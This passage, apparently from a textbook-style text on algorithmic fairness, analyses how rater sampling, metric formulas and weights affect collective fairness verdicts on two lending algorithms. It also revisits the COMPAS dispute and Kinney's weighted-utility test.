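It also depends on who is on the panel. R1, R2 and R3 give A an average of 0.703, and R4 and R5 give it 0.285. If R4 and R5's camp makes up a share s of the raters, and each camp's average stays the same, A's collective score is

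0.703 − 0.418 × s

This reaches 0.6 when s is about 25%. The same calculation for B, which the two camps rate at 0.59 and 0.765, gives four possible outcomes:

| Share of raters in R4 and R5's camp | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | Fair | Unfair | A |
| 6% to 19% | Fair | Fair | A |
| 19% to 25% | Fair | Fair | B |
| Over 25% | Unfair | Fair | B |

The camp's actual share is 40%, which leaves some room for error. But if the panel is meant to represent a wider population, five people are a poor guide to the size of each camp. The standard error measures how far a random sample's average typically lies from the population's. For A it is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, 0.234 / √5, or about 0.10. A is only 0.064 below the threshold, less than one standard error, so five raters are too few to establish whether the population would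 also put it below the threshold.

With 100 randomly sampled raters in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.02. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.495 to 0.577, entirely below 0.6. It still includes 0.5, so 100 raters would not be enough to settle the verdict at that threshold.

Nearly all of this sampling error comes from the split between the camps, which accounts for 96% of the variance in the ratings of A. If 40% of the population belongs to R4 and R5's camp, about a third of random five-person panels will include at most one member of that camp. If everyone rated A at their camp's average, all of those panels would call A fair.

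Comparing A with B requires fewer assumptions but not necessarily fewer raters. People who rate A highly tend to rate B lower, which increases the standard error of B's lead. With five raters, the standard error is 0.15, larger than the lead. With 100 raters, it is 0.03, and the interval for B's lead runs from about 0.07 to 0.18.

These calculations assume random sampling. They do not apply to a panel with the authority to decide for itself, because its average is the collective score, not an estimate of it. A larger sample also does not correct biased recruitment. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative, a gap that recruiting more Claude users would not have closed.

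The analyst's formulas need testing as well. The demographic parity scores, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, are ratios of approval rates. Suppose both algorithms approve 50% of the favoured group, so that A approves 10% of the other group and B approves 40%. If the analyst instead subtracts the gap between the two groups' approval rates from 1, the scores become 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. If the raters keep their weights, all five now rate A above 0.6.

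*One Model Many Scores* recommends a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an evaluation under many defensible combinations of choices. A small one for the lender varies the formula and the share of raters in R4 and R5's camp:

| Parity formula | Camp's share | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 40% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Ratio | 20% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Difference | 40% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
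| Difference | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |

B passes in every row, so the verdict that it is fair is reasonably secure at a threshold of 0.6. A fails only in the first row, which contains the assumptions used so far, so the lender has to defend the ratio and the make-up of the panel before it can defend the verdict on A. Passing in three of the four rows does not make A 75% likely to be fair, because the four combinations of assumptions may not be equally reasonable.

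### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over a fairness verdict also depended on the choice of measure. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

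| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of each group's high-risk defendants had reoffended, which is the comparison in the last row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because they were measuring different things that cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. ProPublica answered that Northpointe described the tool from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

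Chouldechova's identity indicates how much of the disparity follows from the base rates. If 61% of defendants rated higher risk in each group had reoffended, and 63% of reoffenders in each group had been rated higher risk, as in the whole sample, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

ProPublica also tested its cut-off by counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk, which lowered the false positive rates to 16% and 5%. The ratio between the groups' rates rose from about two to about three, while the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. Whether the stricter cut-off made COMPAS fairer therefore depends on the choice between ratios and differences, which also decides the verdict on algorithm A.

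*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing mistake had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, which was Northpointe's measure, but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

### Kinney's test of the weights

Kinney, whose theorem supports adding up weighted utilities, used 7,212 cases from ProPublica's data to see how the overall value of COMPAS changes with the weights. He first turned each score into a probability of reoffending by dividing it by 10, with 0.9999 for a score of 10. He then calculated two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, all of which are 0 at best and otherwise negative:

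- The Brier score, based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, was −0.459.
- The logarithmic score, the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened, was −0.740.
- The equal-opportunity gap was −0.145.

For comparison, assigning every defendant a 50% probability of reoffending would produce a Brier score of −0.5 and a logarithmic score of −0.693. COMPAS did worse than this on the logarithmic score. That may be partly due to Kinney's conversion, since each defendant who scored 10 and did not reoffend enters the logarithmic average as −9.2.

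Kinney describes the equal-opportunity gap as a difference in false negative rates, which are nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else. His positive class is people who do not reoffend, so his "false negatives" are people COMPAS wrongly predicted would reoffend, whom ProPublica called false positives. His figures also differ from ProPublica's because he averages predicted probabilities instead of counting people above a cut-off, and compares Black defendants with all others instead of only white defendants.

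He then assigned each measure a utility of 1 divided by its size, so that smaller errors are worth more, and required the three weights to be positive and sum to 1:

| | First utilities | Revised utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.90 | 1.93 |
| Overall value with equal weights | 3.48 | 1.82 |

With the first utilities, COMPAS gets its highest value when all the weight is on equal opportunity, the criterion on which ProPublica's audit had found it unfair. Each stakeholder in the COMPAS case study of *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* similarly cares about a single metric. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or penalising unfairness more heavily by taking the natural logarithm of the equal-opportunity utility, which reduces it from 6.90 to 1.93.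 With this change, COMPAS gets its highest value when all the weight is on the Brier score.

Neither response is fully convincing. The three measures have different scales, so the fact that 0.459 is larger than 0.145 does not show that COMPAS is more inaccurate than unfair. The second response works only because Kinney changes one utility and not the others. If he took the logarithm of all three, equal opportunity would again have the highest value.

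The logarithm also reduces the reward for making an algorithm fairer. Narrowing the gap from 0.145 to 0.10 adds 3.1 to the original utility but only 0.37 to the revised one. An evaluator who kept the same weights after the revision would therefore care less about equal opportunity when comparing two algorithms. Kinney regards comparison as the main use of the overall value, so testing the weights on two algorithms is more informative than testing them on one.

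The lender can test the results for A and B by lowering the average weight on demographic parity from 0.44 and dividing the weight removed equally between the other two criteria, which start at 0.28 each. A passes the threshold of 0.6 once the weight on demographic parity is down to 0.33, and overtakes B below about 0.29. The lender can then tell its critics how far they would have to move the weights to change each result.

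### What the report should contain

Jafta and colleagues want an audit report to include the choices behind a verdict, the results under neighbouring choices, and the limits of the conclusion. A report on a collective fairness verdict needs similar information. For the running example, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | Five people; how the lender found and paid them; whether the algorithm affects them |
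| Criteria | Demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration; who chose them; which others they rejected and why |
| Scaling | Demographic parity as a ratio of approval rates; the formulas for the other scores; the data and their margin of error |
| Rule | Plain average of the ratings |
| Threshold | 0.6; who set it, when and why |
| Ratings of A | 0.77, 0.68, 0.66, 0.32, 0.25; average 0.536, unfair |
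| Ratings of B | 0.78, 0.75, 0.61, 0.60, 0.56; average 0.66, fair |
| Other rules | Both pass by the median; neither passes by the minimum |
| Sensitivity | A passes at a threshold of 0.5, with under 25% of raters in R4 and R5's camp, or with parity measured as a difference |
| Disagreement | R1, R2 and R3 consider A fair; R1 considers B unfair |

The full list of ratings matters because an average of 0.536 could also come from five people who all found A mediocre.

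The report should also include the reasons of those who disagreed, in their own words where possible. R1's weights suggest that R1 objects to B's calibration score of 0.5, but only R1 can explain why calibration matters so much to them. R4 might say that A's low approval rate for one group reflects a branch that lost its applicants' records. The lender could check that claim and, if it is true, correct the criterion score. It could not have learned of the possible error from a rating of 0.32.
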